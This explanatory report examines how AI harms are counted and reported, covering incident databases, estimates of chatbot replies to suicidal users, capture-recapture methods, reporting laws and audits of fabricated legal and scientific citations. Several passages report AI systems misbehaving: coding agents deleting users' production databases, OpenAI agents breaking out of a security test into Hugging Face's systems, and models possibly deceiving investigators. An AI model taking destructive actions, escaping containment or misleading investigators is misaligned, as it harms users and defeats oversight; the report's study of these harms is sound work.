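The count can rise because people use AI more, because each use has become more dangerous, or because journalists and editors catch a larger share of the harms. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. AI use grew enormously over those years, so the same figures would be consistent with each use having become safer. The OECD says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

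Mengesha and colleagues think trends are more trustworthy than totals. If the chance of a harm being listed is low but steady, it cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. For example, if a database catches 1% of harms in both years and the number of harms doubles, its count should double too.

The chance that an incident gets listed probably changes over time. According to Atherton, the AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, then 109 and 148 in the next two quarters. Part of the increase came from working through old stories, and one incident added in mid-2026 was a wrongful arrest from June 2021. Self-driving incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. Public interest may also affect how many incidents get listed. In Abraham and colleagues' analysis of deepfakes, months with substantially more Google searches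 for the word had 88% more listed incidents than the amount of use and the passage of time would predict, although that result could be due to chance.

Finding out how much people use a system can be just as hard. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used as a stand-in the number of users who had starred eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, giving older stars less weight. Listed incidents peaked at 13.2 a month between February and September 2025, but the stars had multiplied so quickly that the adjusted rate was back near its historical average. The paper leaves open whether the risk had returned to normal or the stand-in had grown faster than the incidents. With a different stand-in, the same incidents might have shown a rising risk.

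Dividing listed incidents by even a good measure of use doesn't give a rate of harm. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million self-driving miles in California, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 self-driving incidents. That is 1.67 incidents per million miles, but it is the rate at which incidents enter the database. Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 9.4 crashes per million miles for 2024 from crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. The two figures cover different places, periods and kinds of event, so the gap between them can't be used as a correction factor, but it does show how misleading the first would be as a crash rate.

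### An attempted rate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately, with whatever public data exist, then comparing two periods. To keep the estimates consistent, they first write a precise question with four parts, which they call SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe.

In their main example, the subject is conversations between American users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, and the team compared 2024 with 2025.

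They found no direct count of such conversations, so they built one up from parts:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 140 million in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. They took the 18% who are American and scaled up for other companies' chatbots using shares of web traffic. This gave 34 million American users a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
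2. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
3. They multiplied by the share of replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. From figures OpenAI had published about its models, they put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
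|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Those with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

On these estimates, the total number of bad replies rose by two-thirds, while the chance of getting one fell by a little under half.

The team had a language model search the AI Incident Database for entries on the same question. Matching entries about individual people tripled, from two in 2024 to six in 2025. Relevant conversations also tripled, so by this count the risk per conversation stayed the same. The search also found six other entries for 2025, of which three reported safety tests and three were general accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. Including them would give a sixfold rise in entries and make the risk per conversation appear to have doubled.

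The estimate in the table is better reasoned than either of these, but it depends heavily on step 3. The user numbers and the 0.15% go into both the harm and the exposure, so errors in them largely cancel when one is divided by the other. That leaves OpenAI's scores for its own models as the main source of error. Those scores come from deliberately difficult test conversations rather than ordinary traffic, so the real share of bad replies in 2024 was probably well below 60%, and the 2.4 million could be several times too high.

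If the scores exaggerate the failures of old and new models equally, the ratio of 0.56 still holds. But if the newer models improved mainly on difficult conversations and not on the far more numerous ordinary ones, the risk per conversation would hardly have changed, and the number of bad replies would have roughly tripled along with use.

Other assumptions affect the totals more than the ratio. The 0.15% is a share of users in a week, but the team treats it as a number of conversations. OpenAI published the figure in October 2025, and the team also applies it to all of 2024. The team assumes that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's and get similar answers. That is doubtful for companion apps such as Character.AI, which had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, is popular with teenagers, and is designed to agree with them. A bad reply also doesn't necessarily cause harm.

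Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and rate their confidence as medium. They ran a simulation that assumed each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It assigned a weight of about 59% to the possibility that use grew while risk per conversation fell, 10% to the possibility that both grew, and 32% to the data being too uncertain to tell. These weights are only as reliable as the assumed error ranges. For self-driving cars, where companies have to report crashes, the same method assigned 91% to the possibility that use grew while crashes per mile fell.

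The method can also yield no answer. The team tried to estimate how often facial recognition leads American police to arrest the wrong person. They found a handful of documented cases a year. For the number of searches, they found a count of about 60,000 by seven federal agencies over several years, but no inventory of searches by state and local police, who do most of them. They concluded that public evidence is not enough to tell whether the risk is rising or falling.

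### Estimating what both lists missed

Surveys can sometimes reveal what share of victims complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 4.8% of American victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. At that rate, the 62,000 complaints the FBI received in 2025 about a common type of cryptocurrency investment fraud would represent about 1.2 million victims. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017, so the share may have changed. They also relied on victims knowing that they had lost money to fraud, and someone with an AI error in their medical record may not know about it.

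Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from two lists drawn from it, without surveying anyone. Biologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their registers.

Suppose one database has 60 incidents of some kind, another has 50, and 10 incidents are on both. The second database has therefore caught 10 of the 60 incidents on the first, or one in six. If it catches one in six of all incidents, and it has 50, there must be about 300 altogether:

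60 × 50 / 10 = 300

Together the lists contain 100 different incidents (60 + 50 − 10), so about 200 are on neither. If the lists had shared only five incidents, the estimated total would have been 600, because a small overlap suggests that each list includes only a small part of the whole.

The calculation works if every incident had some chance of appearing on each list, if appearing on one list didn't change its chance of appearing on the other, and if someone can tell when two entries describe the same event. AI incident databases fail all three conditions to some extent.

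The first failure is the most serious. Suppose that 10,000 harms happen and 300 of them reach the news. Two databases search the news independently and find 60 and 50 of the 300. On average they will share 10, and the formula will correctly give 300, the number of harms in the news. The other 9,700 could not have been on either list, so the overlap gives no information about them. An analyst who took 300 for the total number of harms would be wrong by a factor of more than thirty.

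Even among harms that reach the news, the databases aren't independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Both will almost certainly include a story that runs in fifty newspapers, but they may both miss one that gets a paragraph in a local paper. If widely covered stories raise the overlap in the example from 10 to 30, the estimate falls to 100, even though 300 harms reached the news.

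Mistakes in matching can instead raise the estimate. An analyst may not realize that a lawsuit listed as a new event in the OECD's monitor concerns a death already in the AI Incident Database. Missing five of the 10 matches would double the estimate to 600. Errors in both directions could produce a plausible total by accident.

A second list that didn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims or the results of a records audit, would help a good deal. It could include harms that never made the news, but only if someone had filed a claim or an auditor had found them.

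### What the databases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm is possible. Between February and April 2026, the AI Incident Database added several incidents in which coding agents reportedly destroyed their users' data. A Claude Code agent reportedly deleted an online course provider's production database and its snapshots, and a Cursor agent reportedly deleted another company's production database while working on something else. These incidents don't show how many sessions end this way, but a company about to give an agent access to its own database can learn from them to keep backups where the agent can't reach them.

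An empty search result is much weaker evidence. Abraham and colleagues call the first of their six phases "No Evidenced Occurrence" and explain that it may reflect poor detection or reporting. The OECD likewise accepts that its monitor probably contains only some of the world's AI incidents and hazards.

The number of genuine cases in a database is also a lower bound on how many harms have happened, but someone first has to work out which cases are genuine. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to add up the harms in the 12 self-harm entries for 2025, which gave a range of 10,014 to 110,025. Nearly all of this came from two entries, one of which was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Those users were not all victims of a bad reply, so 10,014 isn't a lower bound on the harms the team wanted to count. The six individual cases are a more sensible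 starting point, but someone still has to establish that the chatbot contributed to each one, since many titles in the database contain the word "allegedly".

A lower bound can be enough for some decisions, even though a lower bound of six is compatible with a true number of ten or a million. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union has documented ten wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, in eight states, up to the end of 2024. A police force doesn't need to know the national rate to require officers to find other evidence before making an arrest.

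For a developer, an entry may be most valuable for its description of how the harm happened. Anthropic's search of its transcripts showed that finding a rare event depends on knowing what trace it leaves. A developer that reads about the deleted databases can search its own agent logs for deletion commands followed by a protest from the user or an attempt to restore a backup. Because it also knows how many sessions it ran, it could then calculate how often its own agents make such deletions, including in sessions whose users never reported them.

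## Who can report an AI harm, and who must?

Incident databases mostly depend on journalists choosing to cover a harm. Someone hurt by an answer that another person asked for can also tell the developer directly, and some laws require companies to report harms, but ordinary harms to third parties seldom qualify for either route.

### Channels for people who never used the system

People can ask OpenAI to keep certain information about them out of ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains. The right comes from privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and inaccuracy is one possible ground for a request. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* quotes OpenAI's warning that it weighs each request against public interests such as access to information and does not guarantee removal.

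OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* counts 76,626 requests to correct personal data in 2024, of which the company completed 75,560 at least in part. The count covers requests from users and doesn't separate false statements in answers from other errors, such as a wrong detail in an account, so it can't show how many non-users discovered that ChatGPT was wrong about them.

A person can use the form only if they know what ChatGPT tells other people about them, and those answers appear on other people's screens. The form also wouldn't have helped the London patient, because his false diagnosis was in his GP's files. It isn't much use to a business either, since it deals with personal information.

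### Wolf River Electric against Google

Wolf River Electric installs solar panels in Minnesota. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed an unusual number of customers cancelling contracts and asked them why, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a reprint from *The New York Times*. The customers had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. The false claim came from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results.

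Wolf River Electric's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), dates the discovery to about September 2, 2024. It describes a summary that cited four web pages as evidence of the lawsuit. One was the attorney general's announcement of a case against ten other parties, and another was a local news report on that case. Neither mentioned Wolf River, according to the complaint. The other two, a newspaper article and a customer review, didn't mention any such lawsuit against the company.

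The same false claim appeared in several forms. One answer described a case running since April 2022, and another described a case from March 2024. A third listed Wolf River among companies the attorney general had sued and mentioned court settlements that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. If Google had corrected one answer, the others could have stayed up.

Wolf River's executives tried Google's correction tools without success and sued in March 2025. A Google spokesman said the company had acted quickly once it found out about the problem. In November 2025, however, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still returned the false claim about a lawsuit.

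The complaint lists $388,000 in cancelled contracts. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), one customer with a $150,000 contract left in March 2025 even though the chief executive had explained that the claims were false. The company says it lost $24.7 million in 2024, more than 60 times the value of the listed contracts. That figure comes from a letter demanding damages, so it may be too high. But some of the difference probably comes from homeowners who read the summary and never called. The sales staff can phone customers who cancel to ask why, but they have no phone numbers for these homeowners.

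No court has yet decided whether Google is liable. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning learned of an AI-written article that falsely said he was on trial for sexual misconduct when people asked him about it. By The Star's count, Americans filed at least six defamation cases over AI-generated content in the two years to November 2025. Such lawsuits have the same bias as news-based databases, since they come from people who discovered the falsehood and had the means to sue.

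A formal complaint doesn't guarantee a correction either. According to ASIS International (2026), Google's AI Overviews linked two Munich publishing companies to fraudulent schemes, and Google did not correct the claims after the companies sent a cease-and-desist letter. The companies sued, and a German court held Google liable. Foo (2026) reported that Google would appeal.

### Turning separate reports into evidence about a system

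A person who complains about an algorithm can't tell from their own case whether they just had bad luck. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, which collects many people's reports about one system and looks for patterns that none of them could see alone. Incident databases, by contrast, mix events from thousands of systems.

Who runs a reporting scheme affects what they know about the harms and what they can do about them. A developer could collect reports on its own chatbot, with transcripts attached, and would know when it had changed the model, but it could also ignore the results or keep them to itself. A hospital could collect reports on a note-writing tool it has bought and complain to the supplier. A charity or government body could collect reports on a bank's lending algorithm. It would know little beyond what people sent in, but it could go to the press or to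 court.

The reports can be free text, which software sorts into groups of similar complaints. In one hospital system, clinicians reported mistakes by an AI note-writer, and researchers clustered the reports to look for errors that could endanger patients. A cluster about medicines that must be taken on a schedule, for example, would be a reason to warn clinicians and contact the supplier. Only healthcare workers who used the tool could report, so a patient in the London man's position would have had to persuade one of them to do it.

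Reports can also be used to test statistically whether a system harms some group more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that compares the group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system was used on.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and 2,000 of them (20%) are over 60. A charity invites applicants to report unfair refusals and receives 200 reports, 70 of them (35%) from people over 60. Their share of the reports is 1.75 times their share of the applicants.

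People over 60 may have suffered more unfair refusals, or they may just complain more. The number of reports per person is the number of harms per person times the number of reports per harm, so:

relative rate of harm = relative share of reports / relative reports per harm

If people over 60 send at most 25% more reports per harm than applicants in general, their rate of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If they might send up to twice as many reports per harm, that minimum falls to 0.875, and the reports no longer show that the bank treated them worse.

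A second version of the calculation gives an absolute rate of harm, but it needs stronger assumptions. Some people will report a refusal that was fair. Let f be how often unharmed members of the group report and t how often harmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate among all applicants. If a share h of the group was harmed, its relative share of reports is f × (1 − h) + t × h. In the paper's example, f is 1, t is 2 and the relative share is 1.5, so h must be 0.5, meaning half the group was harmed. However, nobody can calculate f or t from the reports alone, so somebody has to estimate them from other evidence.

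Because reports arrive one at a time, the charity will want to check the figures as it goes rather than wait a year. With an ordinary significance test, each extra check increases the chance of a false alarm, and after enough checks one becomes likely. The paper uses sequential tests, which require enough evidence to keep the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group below a chosen limit, such as 5%, however often anyone checks. These tests also need a correction for the number of groups. Without it, someone testing 100 groups at the 5% level could expect about five false alarms.

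Dai and colleagues ran the method on mortgage decisions and on reports of vaccine side effects. It picked out groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had originally revealed the problem. When doctors first noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccination, they did not see that the extra risk was mostly in younger men. An earlier breakdown of the reports by age and sex could have shown this.

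The test would miss a fault that harmed everyone equally, since no group would stand out. It also requires knowing who was exposed, which a bank can learn from its list of applicants. Nobody has such a list of the people and businesses that a chatbot has described to strangers, so reports of those harms could be sorted by topic but not compared with the exposed population.

### Who would still not report

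If another group of applicants suffers twice the average rate of harm but sends a quarter as many reports per harm, it will supply half as many reports as its size would suggest and look unusually safe. The test can show that a group is worse off if the assumptions about reporting hold, but a group's absence from the reports is no evidence that it is safe.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may stay silent because the form is a nuisance or because they have never heard of it. Others, including many refused applicants, won't know there is anything to report. Publicity would reach some of them, but it could also attract organized campaigns, like the floods of hostile reviews that products sometimes get online.

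A scheme can also collect many reports and do little with them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing these complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no case in which such a trend led to enforcement or legislation. They attribute this to the emphasis on settling each complaint separately.

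More reporting channels would help. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. Aviation regulators run at least eight voluntary schemes for different kinds of staff. One study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the regulator's systems. Most reports come through one main channel, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere.

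That is almost the opposite of the typical result in the drug studies, but bird strikes and patients' falls are hard to miss. A wrong sentence in a letter is easier to miss, as a drug reaction is.

Pesticides may be a better comparison for AI, because they can harm people who never bought or sprayed them. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments all supply information about pesticide harms. The equivalents for AI might be debt advisers, tenants' groups and consumer helplines, which hear from people whose paperwork has gone wrong and could ask whether an AI tool was involved.

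### What the laws require companies to report

Most of these channels depend on someone choosing to use them. Wei and Heim found that as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. China's rules require companies to tell the government about illegal content and to give users a way to report problems. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

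Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- whether its goal is learning or accountability
- who sends reports and who receives them
- which type of incident it covers, such as safety or rights
- whether it waits for actual harm or includes near misses and hazards
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who gets to know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next

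The American and European laws differ in their details, but all of them put the duty on companies and set a high threshold.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | August 2026 in the original Act |
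| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
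| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents connected with critical harms | 72 hours | A new state office called DIGIT | January 2027 |

"Frontier models" are the most advanced general-purpose models, which California's law defines by the amount of computation used in training. The EU has a similar category for models with "systemic risk".

Suppose a letting agent in a hurry asks a chatbot to turn some notes into a reference for a former tenant. The chatbot mixes up two people in the notes and writes that the tenant left owing rent. The agent sends the reference, another landlord turns the tenant down, and she spends an extra $2,000 on a different flat. She never sees the reference, so she doesn't complain to anyone.

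Article 73 almost certainly wouldn't cover this. The EU counts an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or has one of a list of sensitive uses, such as scoring people's credit or sorting job applications. Drafting letters with a general chatbot isn't on the list. The incident must also be serious, which means it involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An extra $2,000 in rent is unlikely to qualify.

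If a bank's credit-scoring system unlawfully discriminated against an ethnic group, the system would be high-risk and the breach of rights could count as a serious incident, even if each person lost only a few hundred euros. The bank, as deployer, would have to tell the provider about any serious incident it identified, but an individual refusal of credit might not help it identify one.

The starting date in the table could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 73 would apply to few systems during such a delay.

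Article 55 of the AI Act could apply to the company whose model wrote the reference, if the model is large enough. But the incident again has to be serious, and the company has to know about it. Article 85 lets members of the public complain to a market surveillance authority, but the complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, and the error that harmed the tenant may not have broken any of its rules.

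California's threshold is higher still. A critical safety incident includes, for example, a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Members of the public can report such incidents too, but the tenant's $2,000 loss would not qualify. The reports are confidential, and the public is due to get an anonymized summary once a year. New York's law also deals with critical harms from frontier models, so it would not cover the tenant's loss either.

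In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief. This was presumably largely because no one was killed or injured. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation, or require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

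A high threshold is defensible in a law about catastrophes, because an emergency office that also received thousands of complaints about letters and tax returns might take longer to find the report of a dangerous model. But regulators will learn almost nothing about everyday harm from the number of reports filed under these laws. A developer could comply with all four while its products cost strangers millions of dollars in small amounts.

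### Proposals to widen the duties

GovAI recommends including near misses and incidents that happen during training, testing or internal use. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible, and rules on which data developers must preserve. These last two measures would also help with harms far less serious than catastrophes. If the letting agent's software had kept a record of the request, the notes and the model version, an investigator could later find out where the false debt came from. The other proposals would rely mainly on the developer to discover the problem, and none of the seven gives people like the tenant a way to report it.

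Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law covers the wrong systems. It applies to models based on the money and computation used to train them, but a model that was cheap to train can do a lot of damage if it can act on its own and use a web browser or a bank account. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. They mention University of Toronto research in which publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread.

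They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. If the letting agent had used an open-weight model on an office computer, the developer would have had no log of the request and could not have reported the harm, even if the law required it to. The agent or the firm that sold the software would have had to report it instead.

But these firms are numerous and often small. A letting agent with three staff may not know which model its software uses, and won't have anyone to write incident reports. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting easier, which should help, especially if the software fills in the technical details. But the agent would still have to discover the error, and reporting it would mean admitting a mistake that could lead to a claim for compensation.

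### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Similarly, a developer that searches its logs for harm creates records that a court may later order it to hand over. If it finds a fault and doesn't fix it, those records will show that the developer knew about it.

A company's liability for false AI output can depend on what the company knew. In Delaware, Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Google over 22 statements that he says its AI products made about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. To win a defamation case under US law, a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck says he complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and sent letters that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025,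 shortly before the first of the 22 statements.

In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), reasoning that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's answers, who then might have done nothing. Starbuck still has to prove all of this. The judge hadn't seen the letters and, at this stage, had to accept any reasonably conceivable version of events.

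In an earlier case, radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. Walters lost partly because the journalist hadn't believed it, and partly because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that this answer would probably be false. A cautious lawyer comparing the two cases could conclude that receiving complaints increases a company's legal risk.

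But ignorance is not a complete defence. Wolf River is probably not a public figure, in which case it only has to show that Google was negligent, and a company that made no effort to find errors might look more negligent than one that tried. Courts can also treat a refusal to correct a known falsehood as evidence against the company. A developer is probably in the worst position if it received a warning and left it unread, so one that keeps a complaints form has good reason to staff it properly. It has less legal reason to look for harms that nobody has reported.

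Lawsuits can expose evidence that outsiders could not otherwise get. Starbuck alleges that one of Google's AI products told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot's claim about its own history is very weak evidence, and Google calls it unreliable, but the judge has let it stand for now. If the case continues, Starbuck can ask for Google's own records, which he would have had no right to do by filing a reporting form. Those records might show how many people actually received the statements.

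### Making it safer to report

The usual remedy is confidential reporting, in which companies or their staff report a problem to a body that studies it and shares the lesson without revealing who reported it. Wei and Heim explain that this rarely works inside an agency that also issues fines, because people won't volunteer a report that may cost them money. They suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems, such as an aviation-style scheme in which companies share information and another in which citizens' reports can lead to regulatory audits.

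The objection is that confidential reporting helps the company more than the person it harmed. If the letting agent's software supplier confidentially reported that its tool was confusing people's names, other suppliers might fix the same fault, but the tenant would still have a false debt on her record. A scheme could grant confidentiality only if the company notifies identifiable victims. That would discourage some reports, because notified victims could sue.

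GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, under which a company that reports early and candidly gets some legal protection. If the protection is too broad, a careless developer could report a fault and escape the consequences. A narrower version would protect the report but not the underlying facts. US hospitals already have something like this. Material they prepare for and send to a patient safety organization is generally privileged, meaning lawyers can't use it in court, but the patient's medical record is not.

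The hospitals in the audit had that legal protection and still missed about half of the harms, mostly because staff hadn't recognized them as harms. Similar protection for AI might bring out many incidents that developers know about and have kept quiet, but it wouldn't help with the ones nobody has recognized.

Employees who report harms may also need protection from their own company. California's law bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for disclosing serious dangers, but only when the dangers are connected with catastrophic risk. An engineer who reported that a model was getting tenants' names wrong would have to look for protection elsewhere.

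GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, since a company investigating itself has an interest in keeping its findings narrow. Investigators would need access to the logs and the model, but the model might mislead them. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to deceive testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimize this. Logs and documents from outside the model would therefore be safer evidence than the model's own account of what it did.

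Such investigations are also expensive, and they begin only after somebody has found an incident. Nobody would appoint a panel to investigate one tenant's reference. A random audit of AI-written references, like the audit of hospital records, could find the false debt without waiting for the tenant to discover it.

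## Can errors be found in the documents and code that AI helped to write?

An audit of the letting agent's references would start with the letters themselves. The same approach can work wherever AI output ends up in something that lasts, such as a court filing, a scientific paper, a program or a medical note. An investigator doesn't need the developer's logs but does need three things:

- a copy of the output
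- something reliable to check it against
- evidence that an AI system produced it

The mistake in the tenant's reference would probably be hard to detect for three reasons. The letter is in a landlord's inbox, the agent may have thrown away the notes that would reveal the mistake, and nothing in the text shows that a chatbot wrote it. Court filings are much easier to inspect, because other people read them closely and can check whether a cited case exists.

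### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a submission that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When Avianca and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has collected such cases since April 2025. His database contained 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds the court decisions through tips, targeted searches and software. An opposing lawyer or judge has usually already caught the error.

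Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It therefore misses fake citations that nobody looks up, including those in cases that settle before anyone checks. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write either, so the 2,334 cases can't be turned into a rate. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments in England and Wales and found at least 25 cases with AI problems in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

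Much of the harm falls on people who never used the AI. New York judge Linda Kevins warned that fake citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, and may damage the reputations of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. However, in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says that some lawyers who file fake citations still win because they were right on the merits. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. In 2023, for example, a court in Maine dismissed such a person's complaint and imposed legal fees and costs.

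The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin has 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and he mostly credits better AI models. The recent figures may still grow, because some decisions are probably added after the quarter in which they were made. The database held 2,184 cases on October 10, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill, and gained 150 in about the next six weeks, which is more than the 117 it lists for the fourth quarter.

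Courts don't always establish that AI was responsible. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer couldn't explain them but said she had not used generative AI to write that section, and the court didn't determine where they came from. Another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed the case as an AI incident anyway, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). A fake case is strong circumstantial evidence of AI use, but it is rarely enough to identify the model, let alone the version.

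Errors about real cases are harder to find than invented cases. In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a correction the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Software that only checks whether a case exists would have passed both versions.

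Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that put their hallucination rates at 17% to 33%. The opposing side has a strong incentive to read the cited decisions, but if a lawyer's AI tool misses the best argument, the client probably won't find out.

### References to papers that don't exist

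Scientific papers have no opposing side, but they are public and their references follow a standard form, so software can check millions of them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They worked in four steps:

1. Software looked up each reference's title in an index built from two large catalogues of research and found a match for 95.1%.
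2. A language model removed references to things other than academic works and cleaned up titles that the software had misread. This cut the unmatched share to 1.54%.
3. The team searched Google Scholar for the rest.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with its level before ChatGPT, and treated the increase as the work of AI.

The last step made it unnecessary to know who or what had written any particular reference. Suppose 1% of references were unmatched in 2021, because of typing errors and obscure books, and 1.3% are unmatched now. Then about three references in every thousand are probably invented, though nobody can tell which three of the thirteen unmatched ones they are.

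The actual share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022. By August 2025 it had risen by 0.27 percentage points in PubMed Central and 1.91 percentage points on SSRN, a site for social science and law preprints. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025 if the trends up to August continued.

This estimate would include references that became harder to match after 2022 for reasons other than AI. But fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which supports AI as the explanation. The method ignores references that give a real title with the wrong authors or year, so the total could easily be too low.

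Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University found far fewer fabricated references in a larger set. Their audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found 4,046 in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references they could verify. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software used the identifier attached to each reference to retrieve the matching record, compared the two, and searched four databases for any title that didn't match. About 91% of the references it flagged as fabricated were in fact fabricated.

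By the end of 2025, one study was finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 verified references per paper, that is roughly one in 7,700 references. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27%, or one in 370, is about 20 times higher, even though both figures come from PubMed Central.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team could check. According to Practical Neurology, the audit's limits include leaving out references without a PubMed identifier and not estimating how many fabrications it missed. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch one only if the reference used another paper's identifier. The two teams agree that the problem grew quickly. Topaz and colleagues found that the fabrication rate rose more than twelvefold from 2023 to early 2026.

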